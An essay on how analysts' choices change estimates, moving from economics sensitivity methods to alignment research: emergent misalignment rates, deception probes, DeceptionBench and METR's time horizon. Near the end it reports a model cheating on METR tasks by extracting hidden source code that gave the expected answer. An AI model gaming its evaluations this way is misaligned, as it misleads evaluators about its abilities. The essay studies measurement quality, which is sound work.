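Independent evidence, including Young's work on instruments, suggests that standard errors are often too small. But Lang inferred the factor of 1.64 from the same curve of t-values and an assumption about how the sizes of real effects are distributed. If very small real effects are more common than he assumed, he could have mistaken them for noise with understated standard errors. When he kept only one result per article, the factor fell to 1.35 and was no longer significantly different from 1, although the estimated false share was still 35%.

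He did have a reason to reject the simpler model. Its estimates changed when he dropped the results closest to 1.96, and they should have stayed about the same if the model was right. As an outside check, he noted that a team had successfully replicated 11 of 18 laboratory experiments in economics. His preferred model predicts about 10, and the simpler model about 15. Eighteen experiments are too few to show which model is right, and laboratory results may not carry over to natural experiments.

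In this model, a rejection is "false" only if the estimate would average zero over many samples. A confounded study with a large bias therefore counts as a correct rejection, so errors from bad designs would add to the 41%.

Lang also found little sign of p-hacking, even though his sample included the articles Brodeur and colleagues used. He kept only the estimates that the authors emphasized, and adjusted for rounding. There were, if anything, slightly too few results just above 1.96. Whether this test for specification searches finds bunching therefore depends partly on which results the auditors collect.

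### The same data, different analysts

The audits above infer researchers' choices from what they published. Another approach is to give many researchers the same question and data and compare their answers, as Nick Huntington-Klein and colleagues did in "The Influence of Hidden Researcher Decisions in Applied Microeconomics" (2021). Seven economists independently replicated each of two published causal studies. No two reported the same sample size, and for one study they disagreed about the sign of the effect. The standard deviation of their estimates was three to four times the average standard error.

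We can put that into Leamer's formula for total uncertainty, S + M. If the standard error is 1 and the spread between analysts is 3, the total standard deviation is √(1 + 9), or about 3.2. Suppose a treatment has no effect and the analysts' estimates are normally distributed around zero. An analyst who runs one regression, chosen in advance, will get a "significant" result more than half the time. That rate is probably too pessimistic for economics in general, since it rests on two studies and a handful of analysts. It also leaves out any bias that all the analysts share, which would raise the rate further.

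Huntington-Klein and colleagues ran a larger study, "The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics" (2025), to find out which choices cause the spread. They had 146 teams estimate the effect on full-time employment of a programme that gave work permits to some immigrants who had come to the United States as children. Each team did the task three times, with less freedom each time. The table gives the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the teams' answers.

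| What the teams had to share | Spread of estimates (percentage points) | Spread of sample sizes |
|---|---|---|
| The question and the data source | 3.1 | 295,187 |
| The research design as well | 4.0 | 29,144 |
| The cleaned data as well | 2.4 | about 0 |

The teams' estimates moved closer together when they were all given the same cleaned data. Giving them only the same research design did not do this, partly because some teams didn't follow the instructions properly. Data cleaning includes decisions such as who counts as eligible and how to handle missing answers, and journal articles often describe it in a sentence or two. Even with the same design and the same observations, the middle half of the estimates still spanned 2.4 percentage points. The remaining choices included control variables and the form of the regression, which Leamer worried about in 1983.

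Albert Menkveld and many co-authors studied the same problem in finance. In "Nonstandard Errors" (2024), 164 teams used the same record of trades to test six hypotheses about trends in a European futures market. The spread between the teams' estimates, which the paper calls a nonstandard error, was about as large as the ordinary standard error. It was smaller for a simple quantity, such as the share of trading done for clients, than for an abstract one such as market efficiency, which each team first had to decide how to measure. The teams also underestimated how much they would disagree.

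In the finance experiment, peer feedback reduced the spread by about half over several rounds. Journal revisions, by contrast, were found to leave bunching unchanged, though the two studies measured different things. The teams in the finance experiment also saw the five papers that reviewers had rated highest. Some teams may have moved towards those papers, which would reduce disagreement whether or not the papers were right.

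None of these teams had much reason to prefer a significant result, so their disagreement shows how much a specification search could change an estimate, but not how often researchers run one.

### Rerunning the published code

The Institute for Replication, a network of researchers founded by Abel Brodeur, organizes large-scale checks of recent articles. "Mass Reproducibility and Replicability" (2024), by Brodeur and colleagues, covers 110 papers from leading economics and political science journals. More than 85% were fully computationally reproducible, meaning that their code and data gave the published numbers. About a quarter had coding errors, not counting trivial ones such as a wrong file path.

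The teams also ran 5,511 re-analyses with different but reasonable choices. About 70% of them confirmed the original result. Changing the sample or the definition of the outcome weakened the results most. The average t-value was 77% of the original, which would reduce a published t-value of 2.5 to about 1.9.

We would expect some shrinkage from selection, because authors tend to feature their stronger estimates. The 70% is not the probability that a published finding is true. The replicators chose which changes to make, and might have picked the ones they thought most likely to matter. A confounded estimate can also hold up in every re-analysis, as happened with LaLonde's last comparison group for women.

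### Less searching, or searching somewhere else?

There is good evidence that some designs leave less room for a specification search. In LaLonde's data for men, a researcher who wanted a particular answer could have moved the estimate much further toward it with the survey groups than with the randomized control group. The bunching results fit this, since randomized trials and regression discontinuities show the least bunching. Trials may also benefit from advance registration and from editors' willingness to publish null results from experiments.

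In the other designs, much of the search seems to have moved from control variables to other choices. An economist with an instrument no longer needs to try hundreds of control variables, but can try several instruments and keep one with an F-statistic of 11, just above the conventional cutoff of 10. An economist studying a state law can choose the comparison states, the years, the level at which to cluster the standard errors and, since about 2020, one of half a dozen new estimators. The many-analyst studies suggest that such choices, and the data cleaning before them, can change an estimate by more than its standard error.

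Nobody has run the same audits on papers from the 1970s, so we can't say how much specification searching has declined since Leamer complained about it. The pattern across designs suggests that it declines most where a lottery or a cutoff determines the comparison before the researcher sees any outcomes.

The choice of design is the hardest to audit. If an economist tries a border comparison, then an instrument, and publishes whichever gives a clear result, the paper argues well for that design and does not mention the other. A plan registered in advance would reveal the switch, but the data for most natural experiments exist before the study starts, and Torreblanca and colleagues found registered plans in only about 3% of design-based observational studies in 2023.

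## Sensitivity analysis aimed at a named threat

Every research design depends on an assumption, such as parallel trends, that is rarely exactly true. Leamer wanted researchers to show how their conclusions change with their assumptions, but his extreme bounds analysis varied so much at once that few results survived it. Since about 2005, researchers have used a narrower version of his remedy, in which they name one way the study could be wrong and calculate how large that error would have to be to overturn the result.

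Epidemiologists had already done this for smoking. In the 1950s the statistician Ronald Fisher argued that a gene might make people more likely both to smoke and to get lung cancer. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues calculated that such a gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers to explain the whole association. Most experts found that implausible, so Cornfield did not have to show that no such gene existed. Cinelli and colleagues consider the calculation probably the most successful sensitivity analysis anyone has done.

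### Coefficients that barely move

Economists had long used an informal version of this check. If a coefficient hardly changed when they added control variables, they concluded that the variables they couldn't measure would not change it much either.

In a 2005 study of Catholic schools, Joseph Altonji, Todd Elder and Christopher Taber calculated how strong selection on unobserved characteristics would have to be, relative to selection on observed ones, to explain the whole estimated effect. Selection here means how strongly each set of characteristics is related to the treatment. They suggested treating a result as robust if the required ratio was above 1.

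Oster (2016), in *Unobservable Selection and Coefficient Stability*, added that a stable coefficient means little by itself. A control that explains almost nothing about the outcome will barely move the coefficient, however biased it is. She therefore compared the change in the coefficient with the change in R-squared (R²). Her approximation is

adjusted estimate = B − δ × (A − B) × (Rmax − R_B) / (R_B − R_A).

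A is the coefficient without controls and B is the coefficient with them. R_A and R_B are the R-squared values of those two regressions. Rmax is the R-squared the regression would have if it also included the omitted variables. δ is the ratio of selection on unobserved variables to selection on observed ones, so δ = 1 means equal selection.

Suppose the coefficient is 10 without controls, with an R-squared of 0.10, and 8 with them, with an R-squared of 0.30. If Rmax is 0.39 and selection is equal, the adjusted estimate is 8 − 2 × 0.09 / 0.20, or 7.1. The controls explained another 20% of the variation and moved the coefficient by 2, so omitted variables that explain a further 9% should move it by 0.9.

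| Coefficient without and with controls | R-squared without and with controls | Rmax | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 8 | 0.10 and 0.30 | 0.39 | 7.1 |
| 10 and 8 | 0.10 and 0.30 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 10 and 9.5 | 0.10 and 0.11 | 0.39 | −4.5 |

The coefficient in the bottom row looks the most stable, but the adjustment reverses its sign, because the controls explained so little.

The first two rows differ only in Rmax. Altonji, Elder and Taber set it to 1, which is too strict if the outcome contains measurement error that no variable could explain. Oster suggested 1.3 times the R-squared with controls, which gives the 0.39 above. She chose 1.3 because at least 90% of the results in a sample of randomized trials would survive it. About 45% of the non-randomized results she collected would also survive. Choosing the multiplier from randomized trials doesn't establish how much the omitted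 variables explain in a study without randomization.

Oster also tested the method on wage data constructed so that she knew the true effect. She hid some of the control variables and used the rest to calculate a range for the effect. This range included the true effect in 89% of cases, compared with only 62% for the ordinary confidence interval. That is encouraging, but the hidden variables came from the same list as the visible ones, so they may have resembled the visible ones more than a typical omitted variable would.

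In practice the two sets can be quite different. If the farmer chose plots for their sunlight, records of rainfall and soil depth may not help estimate the bias from light. *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (2026) notes that the formal literature gives no general reason to assume that bias from observed variables is a guide to bias from unobserved ones. In a real example, LaLonde's last comparison group for women gave stable but wrong estimates, probably because the surveys had not recorded what made some women apply for the programme.

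### When the sign changes before the estimate reaches zero

Researchers who use Oster's method often report the δ that would reduce the estimate to exactly zero. In the worked example it is 8 / 0.9, or about 8.9, so selection on the omitted variables would have to be almost nine times as strong as selection on the controls. *The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients* (Masten and Poirier, 2022) showed that a much smaller δ may be enough to reverse the sign.

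Reversing an estimate's sign can require a smaller δ than reducing the estimate to zero, even though it requires a larger bias. Oster's approximation gives one answer for each δ, but her exact method requires solving a cubic equation that can have three solutions, all consistent with the same data. As δ changes, a negative solution can appear without any solution having passed through zero.

Masten and Poirier's main example is a study of 229 German towns and cities by Shanker Satyanath, Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth. It found that more people joined the Nazi party in places with more clubs and associations, with an estimated effect of 0.17. With Rmax set to 1, an effect of exactly zero requires a δ of −32, meaning that selection on unobserved variables is 32 times as strong as selection on observed ones and in the opposite direction. But a δ of 0.586 is enough for the data to be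 consistent with a negative effect.

They also proved that the δ needed to change an estimate's sign is never above 1. Since 1 is the usual cutoff, no result's sign would count as robust. The proof depends on an extreme case in which the omitted variable explains almost all the variation in the treatment that the controls leave unexplained. The regression then cannot separate the effects of the treatment and the omitted variable, so their coefficients become enormous as δ approaches 1. At a δ of 0.99, one solution for the German data is −18.66, about 110 times the size of the original estimate.

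Nobody would believe that number, so Masten and Poirier suggest that researchers also state the largest bias they consider plausible. This is close to what Leamer wanted in 1983. If the bias in the German study is at most twice the estimate, the δ needed to change the sign is 2.83 with Oster's rule for Rmax, but still only 0.68 with an Rmax of 1.

Masten and Poirier also re-examined 29 regressions from 11 articles in leading journals, all of which were robust by the usual standard for Oster's rule. The median δ needed to bring the estimate to zero was 2.46, but the median needed to change its sign was 1.21, even after they limited the bias to ten times the estimate. Many of the results would therefore still pass a cutoff of 1, but by much less than readers would have thought.

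### How strong an omitted variable must be

δ can also be misleading because it combines the omitted variable's relationships with the treatment and with the outcome. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, point out that if light is ten times as strongly related as soil depth to both fertilizer and yield, δ is 1, which researchers would describe as equal selection. It is also 1 if light is ten times weaker on both counts. Only Rmax distinguishes the two cases.

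Cinelli and Hazlett instead describe an omitted variable by two percentages. The first is how much it explains of the variation in the treatment that the controls leave unexplained. The second is how much it explains of the variation in the outcome that the controls and the treatment leave unexplained. Their robustness value (RV) is how large both percentages must be to reduce the estimate to zero, which is also the threshold for changing its sign.

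An analyst can calculate it from an ordinary regression table. Let f be the absolute t-value divided by the square root of the degrees of freedom, which is the number of observations minus the number of estimated coefficients. If an omitted variable explains a share p of the remaining variation in the treatment and q of that in the outcome, then

bias / estimate = √(q × p / (1 − p)) / f.

Setting this ratio to 1 and both shares to RV gives RV / √(1 − RV) = f, and solving for RV gives

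RV = ½ × [√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²].

For a t-value of 4 and 400 degrees of freedom, f is 4 / 20 = 0.2 and RV is about 18%. An omitted variable could account for the whole estimate if it explained 18% of the remaining variation in both the treatment and the outcome, but not if it explained less than 18% of each. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) points out that a variable that explains less of one has to explain more of the other to account for the whole estimate. If it explains all the remaining variation in the outcome, it needs to explain only 3.8% of that in the treatment.

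The threshold for losing statistical significance is lower. In this example, an omitted variable that explained about 10% of each would be enough.

A t-value of 4 is less reassuring in a large data set than in a small one. With 40,000 degrees of freedom, f is only 0.02 and RV is about 2%. If a sample with about 400 degrees of freedom quadruples and the t-value doubles from 4 to 8, RV stays at 18%. This fits Leamer's S + M formula, in which more observations raise the t-value without reducing the misspecification uncertainty M. Unlike Leamer's formula, RV does not require a probability distribution for the bias.

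A high RV means that the sign of an estimate is robust to omitted variables, but its size may not be. The farmer who omitted light got a coefficient of 3 with a t-value of 7.5. With 400 degrees of freedom, RV is 31%. But the true coefficient is 2, so light has to account for only a third of the estimate, which it could do by explaining about 12% of the remaining variation in both fertilizer and yield. Analysts can calculate this lower threshold with Cinelli and Hazlett's formula by multiplying f by the share of the estimate that the bias would have to explain.

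Whether 18% is a lot depends on the subject. Cinelli and Hazlett's example is a survey from Darfur, in western Sudan, where government aircraft and militias attacked villages in 2003 and 2004. People who had been injured held more favourable views of peace, with a t-value of 4.18 and an RV of 13.9%. A critic might say that people in the centre of a village were more likely to be injured and also had different political views.

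Cinelli and Hazlett used gender as a benchmark. The attackers knew almost nothing about individual villagers, but they targeted women for sexual violence, so gender was probably the strongest influence on who was harmed within a village. An omitted variable as strong as gender would explain at most about 1% of the remaining variation in injury and 12% of that in attitudes, and would leave 77% of the estimate. One three times as strong would leave 32%, which might no longer be statistically significant. Without knowing how the attacks happened, a reader would have no reason to think that gender was a demanding benchmark.

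### Trends that are not quite parallel

Difference-in-differences studies need a separate method, because the threat is that the groups would have diverged even without the treatment. Jonathan Roth showed that passing a test for earlier differences in trend is weak evidence that there are none. In "A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends" (2023), Ashesh Rambachan and Roth proposed using the earlier data to judge how large a violation of parallel trends might be, rather than to run a pass-or-fail test.

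In one version, the researcher assumes that the gap between the groups would have changed from one period to the next by at most k times its largest change before the policy. This gives a range of possible effects for each value of k.

Suppose the gap between two states never changed by more than 1 unit in a year before a policy, then grew by 3 in the first year after it. If k is 1, the trends could account for up to 1 unit in either direction, so the effect is between 2 and 4. If k is 2, the effect is between 1 and 5. The range reaches zero when k is 3, which is the breakdown value.

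Violations can add up over time. If the gap is still 3 units larger after two years, k = 1 allows a bias of up to 2 units and the breakdown value falls to 1.5. These figures ignore sampling error. Rambachan and Roth's confidence intervals include it, which lowers the breakdown value further. Imprecise earlier data therefore weaken the conclusion, whereas they make a conventional pre-trend test easier to pass.

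A breakdown value of 1.5 means that the conclusion holds unless, without the policy, the groups would have diverged more than 1.5 times as fast as in their worst earlier year. The reader has to judge whether that is plausible. If a recession hit one of the states just as the policy began, 1.5 is not reassuring. If the earlier years already included such a recession and nothing similar happened afterwards, even a value of 1 may be good enough.

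A different version suits groups that were already drifting apart steadily. The researcher extends the earlier trend and states how much its slope might have changed without the policy. If the gap grew by 2 units a year before the policy and by 3 after it, extending the trend gives an estimated effect of 1. The effect is still positive if the slope would otherwise have risen by less than 1.

Neither version would have helped Card and Krueger, whose minimum-wage survey had only one round before the increase.

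### Running every defensible specification

The many-analyst studies found a different problem, in which many small choices about data and methods together changed the estimate. "Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis" (Steegen et al., 2016) proposed that researchers list the defensible options for each choice, run the analysis with every combination and report all the results. The paper applied this method to a study that linked women's menstrual cycles to their religious and political attitudes. The researchers could have classified women's fertility and relationship status in several reasonable ways, and the results depended heavily on which classifications they used.

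Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson developed a similar method, the specification curve. The researcher plots the estimates from lowest to highest and shows below each one the choices that produced it. A reader can then see, for example, that all the negative estimates come from regressions that drop the same year. The three researchers re-examined a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people by running 1,728 specifications, and only a small share gave a significant result.

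They also proposed a test of the curve as a whole. The researcher shuffles the treatment at random among the observations, which removes any real link with the outcome, and recalculates the curve. Repeating this hundreds of times shows how often chance alone produces as many significant results as the real data. Sala-i-Martin's overlapping growth regressions lacked such a test. The test addresses only chance, however, so a confounded treatment can easily pass it.

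The main objection is that a summary of many specifications is misleading if some of them are invalid. Suppose the farmer faces five yes-or-no choices, including whether to control for light. Of the 32 specifications, the 16 with light give a coefficient of about 2 and the 16 without it give about 3. The average of 2.5 is wrong, even though half the specifications are right. If the farmer also has two poor measures of light and treats them as equally good alternatives, most specifications are biased and the average moves closer to 3.

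In "A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse" (2021), Marco Del Giudice and Steven Gangestad argued that researchers should combine options only when they have reason to think the options are equally good. If one option is clearly better, the others do not belong in the analysis. If nobody knows which is better, showing the results separately is more informative than pooling them.

Defenders of these methods can reply that researchers should screen the specifications for validity before seeing any results. Otherwise a farmer who prefers the coefficient of 3 may decide that the light meter was unreliable, and a critic may find a reason to exclude everything else. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026), which uses AI agents to generate such sets of analyses, describes this as a persistent problem. Researchers need to define reasonable specifications without rationalizing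 them afterwards, and keep anyone from constructing the set selectively. One solution is to have outside experts judge written descriptions of the specifications that omit the estimates.

This screening works only if the data contain at least one valid specification. If nobody measured light, the curve would be almost flat at about 3, just as the extreme bounds would be narrow. The spread of a specification curve can therefore reveal only part of M.

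### The judgement that remains

The threshold methods turn a vague dispute about whether an assumption holds into a more specific one about whether a violation of a given size is plausible. The data cannot settle that question either. Benchmarks help, but the researcher has to choose them. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) notes that the relative importance of observed and unobserved variables can be defined in many ways, each leading to a different robustness check.

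In practice, many researchers rely on conventions. Masten and Poirier surveyed 31 articles that used or cited Oster's method in the five leading economics journals from 2019 to 2021. Fourteen reported the δ that would reduce the estimate to zero, but only three of those tried more than one value of Rmax. Of the 13 that reported an adjusted estimate, 11 did so only for δ = 1. With a fixed cutoff, an economist could also try different sets of controls until δ exceeds 1, much as some seem to have looked for instruments with an F-statistic just above 10.

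Many studies report no formal sensitivity analysis. Cinelli and Hazlett found 64 articles from 2017 in three leading political science journals that clearly relied on a causal design other than a randomized experiment. Only four of them went beyond trying various specifications.

These methods also usually deal with one threat at a time. Cinelli and colleagues note that most of the research concerns unmeasured confounding, although attrition and measurement error can bias even randomized trials. They add that handling several biases together remains an open problem. Suppose an estimate is 3, and readers agree that neither confounding nor measurement error could plausibly create a bias of more than 2. Neither bias alone could plausibly account for the whole estimate, but a bias of 1.5 from each would.

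## Analysis choices behind the numbers in alignment research

Alignment researchers can run experiments that most economists can't. To find out how training affects a language model, they can train two copies on different data and compare them, rather than look for a natural experiment. But they still have to turn thousands of written answers into a number, and the choices they make in doing so can change that number by much more than its error bar suggests.

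### How researchers produce a misalignment rate

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of insecure computer code. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, specialized set of data. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, and others have since measured how often it appears after other kinds of training.

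Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, describe each step of one such measurement. They fine-tuned a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 5,000 exchanges that expressed unpopular but harmless tastes in art, music and architecture. They then asked it eight open-ended questions 150 times each, for a total of 1,200 answers. A second language model, GPT-4o mini, acted as the judge and scored each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment with human values. The researchers kept the 918 answers that scored above 50 for coherence and counted 54 of them (5.88%) as misaligned because their alignment scores were below 30.

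A reader who sees only the 5.88% doesn't see these choices:

| Step | What Gupta and colleagues did | Another defensible choice |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Used eight from the original study | Use a larger or different set |
| Answers | Sampled 150 per question, with the usual amount of randomness | Reduce the randomness |
| Judge | GPT-4o mini | A newer model, or people |
| Judge's instructions | Mentioned a worry that the model might be harmful | Use neutral wording |
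| Score | Averaged the judge's possible scores | Take the single likeliest score |
| Threshold | Below 30 | 30 or below, or another cutoff |
| Denominator | Coherent answers only | All 1,200 answers, which gives 4.5% |

The judge's instructions, which came from earlier studies, tell it to give a number when unsure so that the researchers don't miss harmful cases. Gupta and colleagues suspect that such wording makes judges more biased.

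### Scoring the same answers again

Gupta and colleagues scored the same answers in several ways to see how much the scoring matters. The answers came from their own model, a second model they had trained on harmless questions and answers with a scatological theme, and a model that David Kaczér and colleagues had trained on a legal dataset.

| Training data | Judge | Score used | Misaligned if boundary scores count | Misaligned if they don't |
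|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | GPT-4o mini | Likeliest | 42.00% | 26.87% |
| Legal | GPT-4o mini | Weighted average | 32.71% | 32.71% |
| Unpopular tastes | GPT-4o mini | Likeliest | 9.62% | 3.72% |
| Unpopular tastes | GPT-4o mini | Weighted average | 5.88% | 5.88% |
| Unpopular tastes | GPT-5 mini | Single score | 12.87% | 8.02% |
| Scatological | GPT-4o mini | Likeliest | 6.78% | 3.15% |
| Scatological | GPT-4o mini | Weighted average | 4.52% | 4.52% |
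| Scatological | GPT-5 mini | Single score | 7.18% | 5.18% |

The legal rate changes by 15 percentage points depending on whether "below 30" includes 30. Judges tend to give round numbers, so many answers are exactly 30.

The weighted average avoids this. A language model gives each possible reply a probability. If the judge puts 60% on a score of 30 and 40% on a score of 20, the weighted score is 26 and the answer counts as misaligned. If the 40% is on a score of 40 instead, the weighted score is 34 and the answer doesn't count as misaligned. Few weighted scores are exactly 30, so the treatment of ties hardly matters. The cutoff of 30 is still a convention, though, and careful human readers would not necessarily find a rate closer to 32.71% than to the other two figures.

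Changing the judge has a similar effect. When boundary scores are excluded, the rate for unpopular tastes is 3.72% with GPT-4o mini as judge and 8.02% with GPT-5 mini. Across both judges and both treatments of boundary scores, the rate ranges from 3.7% to 12.9%. The researchers could not calculate weighted scores for GPT-5 mini because OpenAI doesn't provide the probabilities needed.

Gupta and colleagues recommend treating these rates as relative measures, and their table gives some support for this. The model trained on unpopular tastes has a higher rate than the scatological one in every comparison, so the order is sturdy in Leamer's sense. But the gap varies from 0.6 to 5.7 percentage points, and the smallest gap is well within sampling error.

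### Which questions, and which training run

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that Betley and colleagues chose the eight questions after seeing results, because the answers were interesting. The original study also had 48 preregistered questions. Schreiber and Goldstein report a misalignment rate of 20% on the selected eight and 6% on the 48.

Both figures come from the original study, so the lower one isn't a failed replication. The 20% is correct for those eight questions and misleads only a reader who takes it as the rate for open-ended questions in general. The 6% also depends on the choice of questions, and a list with more everyday questions would probably have given an even lower rate.

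Schreiber and Goldstein also repeated the experiment on GPT-4o. On the eight questions, 7.5% of the answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 0.2% after training on secure code. The effect is clear, but the rate is well under half the original 20% on the same questions. A different judge or a different training run could explain the gap, but the two percentages alone aren't enough to tell which.

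The average alignment score was 11.7 points lower after training on insecure code than after training on secure code on the set of eight questions, and 6.5 points lower on the set of 48. Among the eight questions, the gap ranged from 2 points on a question about a troublesome husband to 32 points on "What is your wish?"

Retraining a model can also change the conclusion. Schreiber and Goldstein trained most of their 12 open models twice, with different random seeds, which set the chance elements of training. Two models showed significant emergent misalignment both times, and three showed it only once. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, the p-value was 0.051 with one seed and below 0.001 with the other. A researcher who trained that model only once would have reported either a clear effect or no significant effect, depending on the seed.

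They then looked at earlier stages of training and found that models had usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned elsewhere. They concluded that developers can mostly avoid emergent misalignment by stopping training sooner. The evidence for the order of events is useful, but their test for a "safe" stage is weak. They picked the latest stage at which the difference from the secure-code model was not statistically significant. Like a test for parallel trends, this can miss a real difference, and picking the latest stage that passes favours stages where chance hid one.

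### Compared with what?

Gupta and colleagues ran the experiment to show that harmless data can produce an alarming-sounding rate of misalignment. The rate was 5.88% for a model trained only on unpopular tastes and 4.52% after training on scatological data, which were also harmless. For comparison, they cite a rate of 4.01% that Kaczér and colleagues found after training a model on deliberately misaligned code. If harmless data can produce as much misalignment as harmful data, a rate of 4% after harmful training doesn't show that the harm in the data caused it. Fine-tuning may instead have undone some of the model's earlier safety training.

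This doesn't explain the GPT-4o result, where the comparison model, trained on secure code, gave almost no misaligned answers. The two findings are compatible, because a small Llama model may be easier to disturb than GPT-4o. Schreiber and Goldstein found no significant difference between training on insecure and secure code in the same small Llama model that Gupta and colleagues used.

Choosing harmless training data is thus much like LaLonde's choice of a comparison group. Secure code matches insecure code in length, format and subject, so it isolates the effect of the security flaws fairly well. Training on unpopular tastes tests the broader possibility that any unusual data would have the same effect. A study could find a difference between insecure and secure code but none between insecure code and unpopular tastes.

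### What an error bar covers

For years, developers often published evaluation scores without error bars. In "Adding Error Bars to Evals" (2024), Evan Miller proposed treating the questions in an evaluation as a sample from a much larger set that the researcher could have asked. The standard error then measures how much the score would vary from one sample of questions to another. The calculation has to allow for groups of related questions, because ten questions about the same passage give less information than ten unrelated ones.

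The difference can be large. In Schreiber and Goldstein's GPT-4o experiment, the simple average of the eight gaps between secure and insecure models is 12.9 points. The gaps vary so much between questions that this average has a standard error of about 4.2 points. With only eight questions, the 95% interval extends about 2.4 standard errors on each side, from 3 to 23 points. Schreiber and Goldstein also report the difference in standard-deviation units as 0.78, with an interval from 0.71 to 0.84. That interval is far too narrow to account for the variation between questions. Sampling more answers to the same eight questions would narrow it further without adding information about other questions.

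Even the wider interval assumes that someone drew the questions at random. It can't correct for having picked the eight most interesting ones.

All of this is sampling uncertainty. The choice of judge, threshold and instruction wording creates misspecification uncertainty, and we can roughly compare the two using the unpopular-tastes model. If we treat its 918 answers as independent, the standard error of the 5.88% is 0.78 percentage points and the 95% interval runs from about 4.3% to 7.4%. The five scoring methods in the table, counting the weighted average once, give rates with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. Leamer's formula combines the two uncertainties into a total of √(0.78² + 3.5²), or about 3.6 points. Collecting four times as many answers would only reduce the total to about 3.5.

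The 3.5 is only illustrative, since Gupta and colleagues picked the five methods to show how much the results could vary, and a reader may consider some methods better than others. The figure also excludes any error that all the judges share. Repeating a measurement doesn't reveal such errors, as Schreiber and Goldstein's checks on their own judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, show. When Haiku rescored the same answers, it gave identical scores 94% of the time, but it agreed only moderately with a second judge, GPT-4.1-mini.

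### Whether the score measures what its name says

A precise rate is of little use if it measures the wrong thing. This problem of construct validity is serious for concepts such as deception, which involve intentions that nobody can observe directly.

Some researchers try to detect deception with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity while it writes. Gupta and colleagues tested two probes, trained by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues on Llama-3.3-70B, with answers that were false but not deceptive. In some, the model was following a prompt to be sarcastic or to play a game of "wrong answers only". In others, it was playing an actor rehearsing a student's made-up excuse. Both probes flagged between 87% and 100% of these answers as deceptive.

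The probes did better on other tests, raising false alarms less than 36% of the time when the model translated or paraphrased someone else's lie, or answered as an alien new to Earth. When it answered as a medieval peasant, one probe flagged 96% of the answers and the other only 4%. The probes therefore seem to respond partly to false statements and role-play rather than to an intention to deceive. Gupta and colleagues caution that other probes and models may behave differently. They also averaged one probe's output over the whole answer, whereas its developers had used only part of the text, and this may have contributed to the failures.

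The test questions can have the same problem. Gupta and colleagues examined DeceptionBench, a set of 150 scenarios for measuring deception, and found that in 27 of them at least one version of the prompt left out a fact the model needed. In one scenario, a wealthy client asks an assistant to show the tax authority a certificate for a $50,000 donation. Only the judge's notes mention that the client never made the donation. A model that hands over the certificate counts as deceptive, although it had no way of knowing that the certificate was false. The benchmark's developers reported 97.1% agreement between the judge and human raters, but raters who also know that the donation was never made will agree with the judge.

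"Measuring what matters" (2025), by Andrew Bean and colleagues, is a systematic review of language-model benchmarks. Gupta and colleagues report from its data that four of the nine safety benchmarks had no definition of what they measured, and eight had no human results for comparison. Nine benchmarks are too few for a reliable percentage, but each missing definition is a serious fault.

"Lessons from a Chimp" (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, makes a broader criticism by comparing research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. It argues that researchers in both fields relied on anecdotes, attributed too many human traits to their subjects and described behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires without good reason. Mayne, in *AI Safety Researchers Should Care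 About Eval Quality*, reports that the paper had a mixed reception. He thinks few people would dispute its advice to define concepts carefully and use control conditions, and suspects the disagreement is about how far the scheming studies fall short and how much this matters.

### METR's time horizon

Forecasters also rely on a measure of what AI systems can do. METR, a non-profit organization that tests AI models, estimates a model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. METR gives each model about 230 tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the length of the task:

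chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β).

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β measures how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. With h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, the chance of success is 50% on a 12-hour task and 80% on a task of about 1.2 hours.

In June 2026 METR ran these tasks on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. In its report on the evaluation, METR (2026) explains that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. On one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depends on what METR does with those attempts:

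| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Left out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Counts as success | More than 270 | Not given |

The interval for the usual rule excludes both other estimates because it doesn't account for the choice of rule. That choice also affects the model's ranking. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that an estimate of 11.3 hours puts the model about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind the newer Claude Mythos.

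Each rule has a drawback. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success treats cheating as evidence of skill. Leaving it out has the same problem as ignoring the pupils who left Tennessee's large classes, because the remaining attempts may not be typical. Here, it also removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

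METR published all three figures and said that none was a robust measurement. A typical economics article in 1983 would have reported only the 11.3 and its interval. METR concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI had the right to review the report, though METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review.

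### The effect of the curve

METR had already examined its statistical model. In a post from March 2026, METR (2026) explained that its fitting procedure had contained a mistake, a penalty that made all the curves too shallow. Fixing it reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The post then tried other choices that a reasonable analyst could have made. These are some of the results for Claude Opus 4.6:

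| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 11 h 59 min |
| Same, with failures on tasks under 15 minutes changed to successes | About 9 h |
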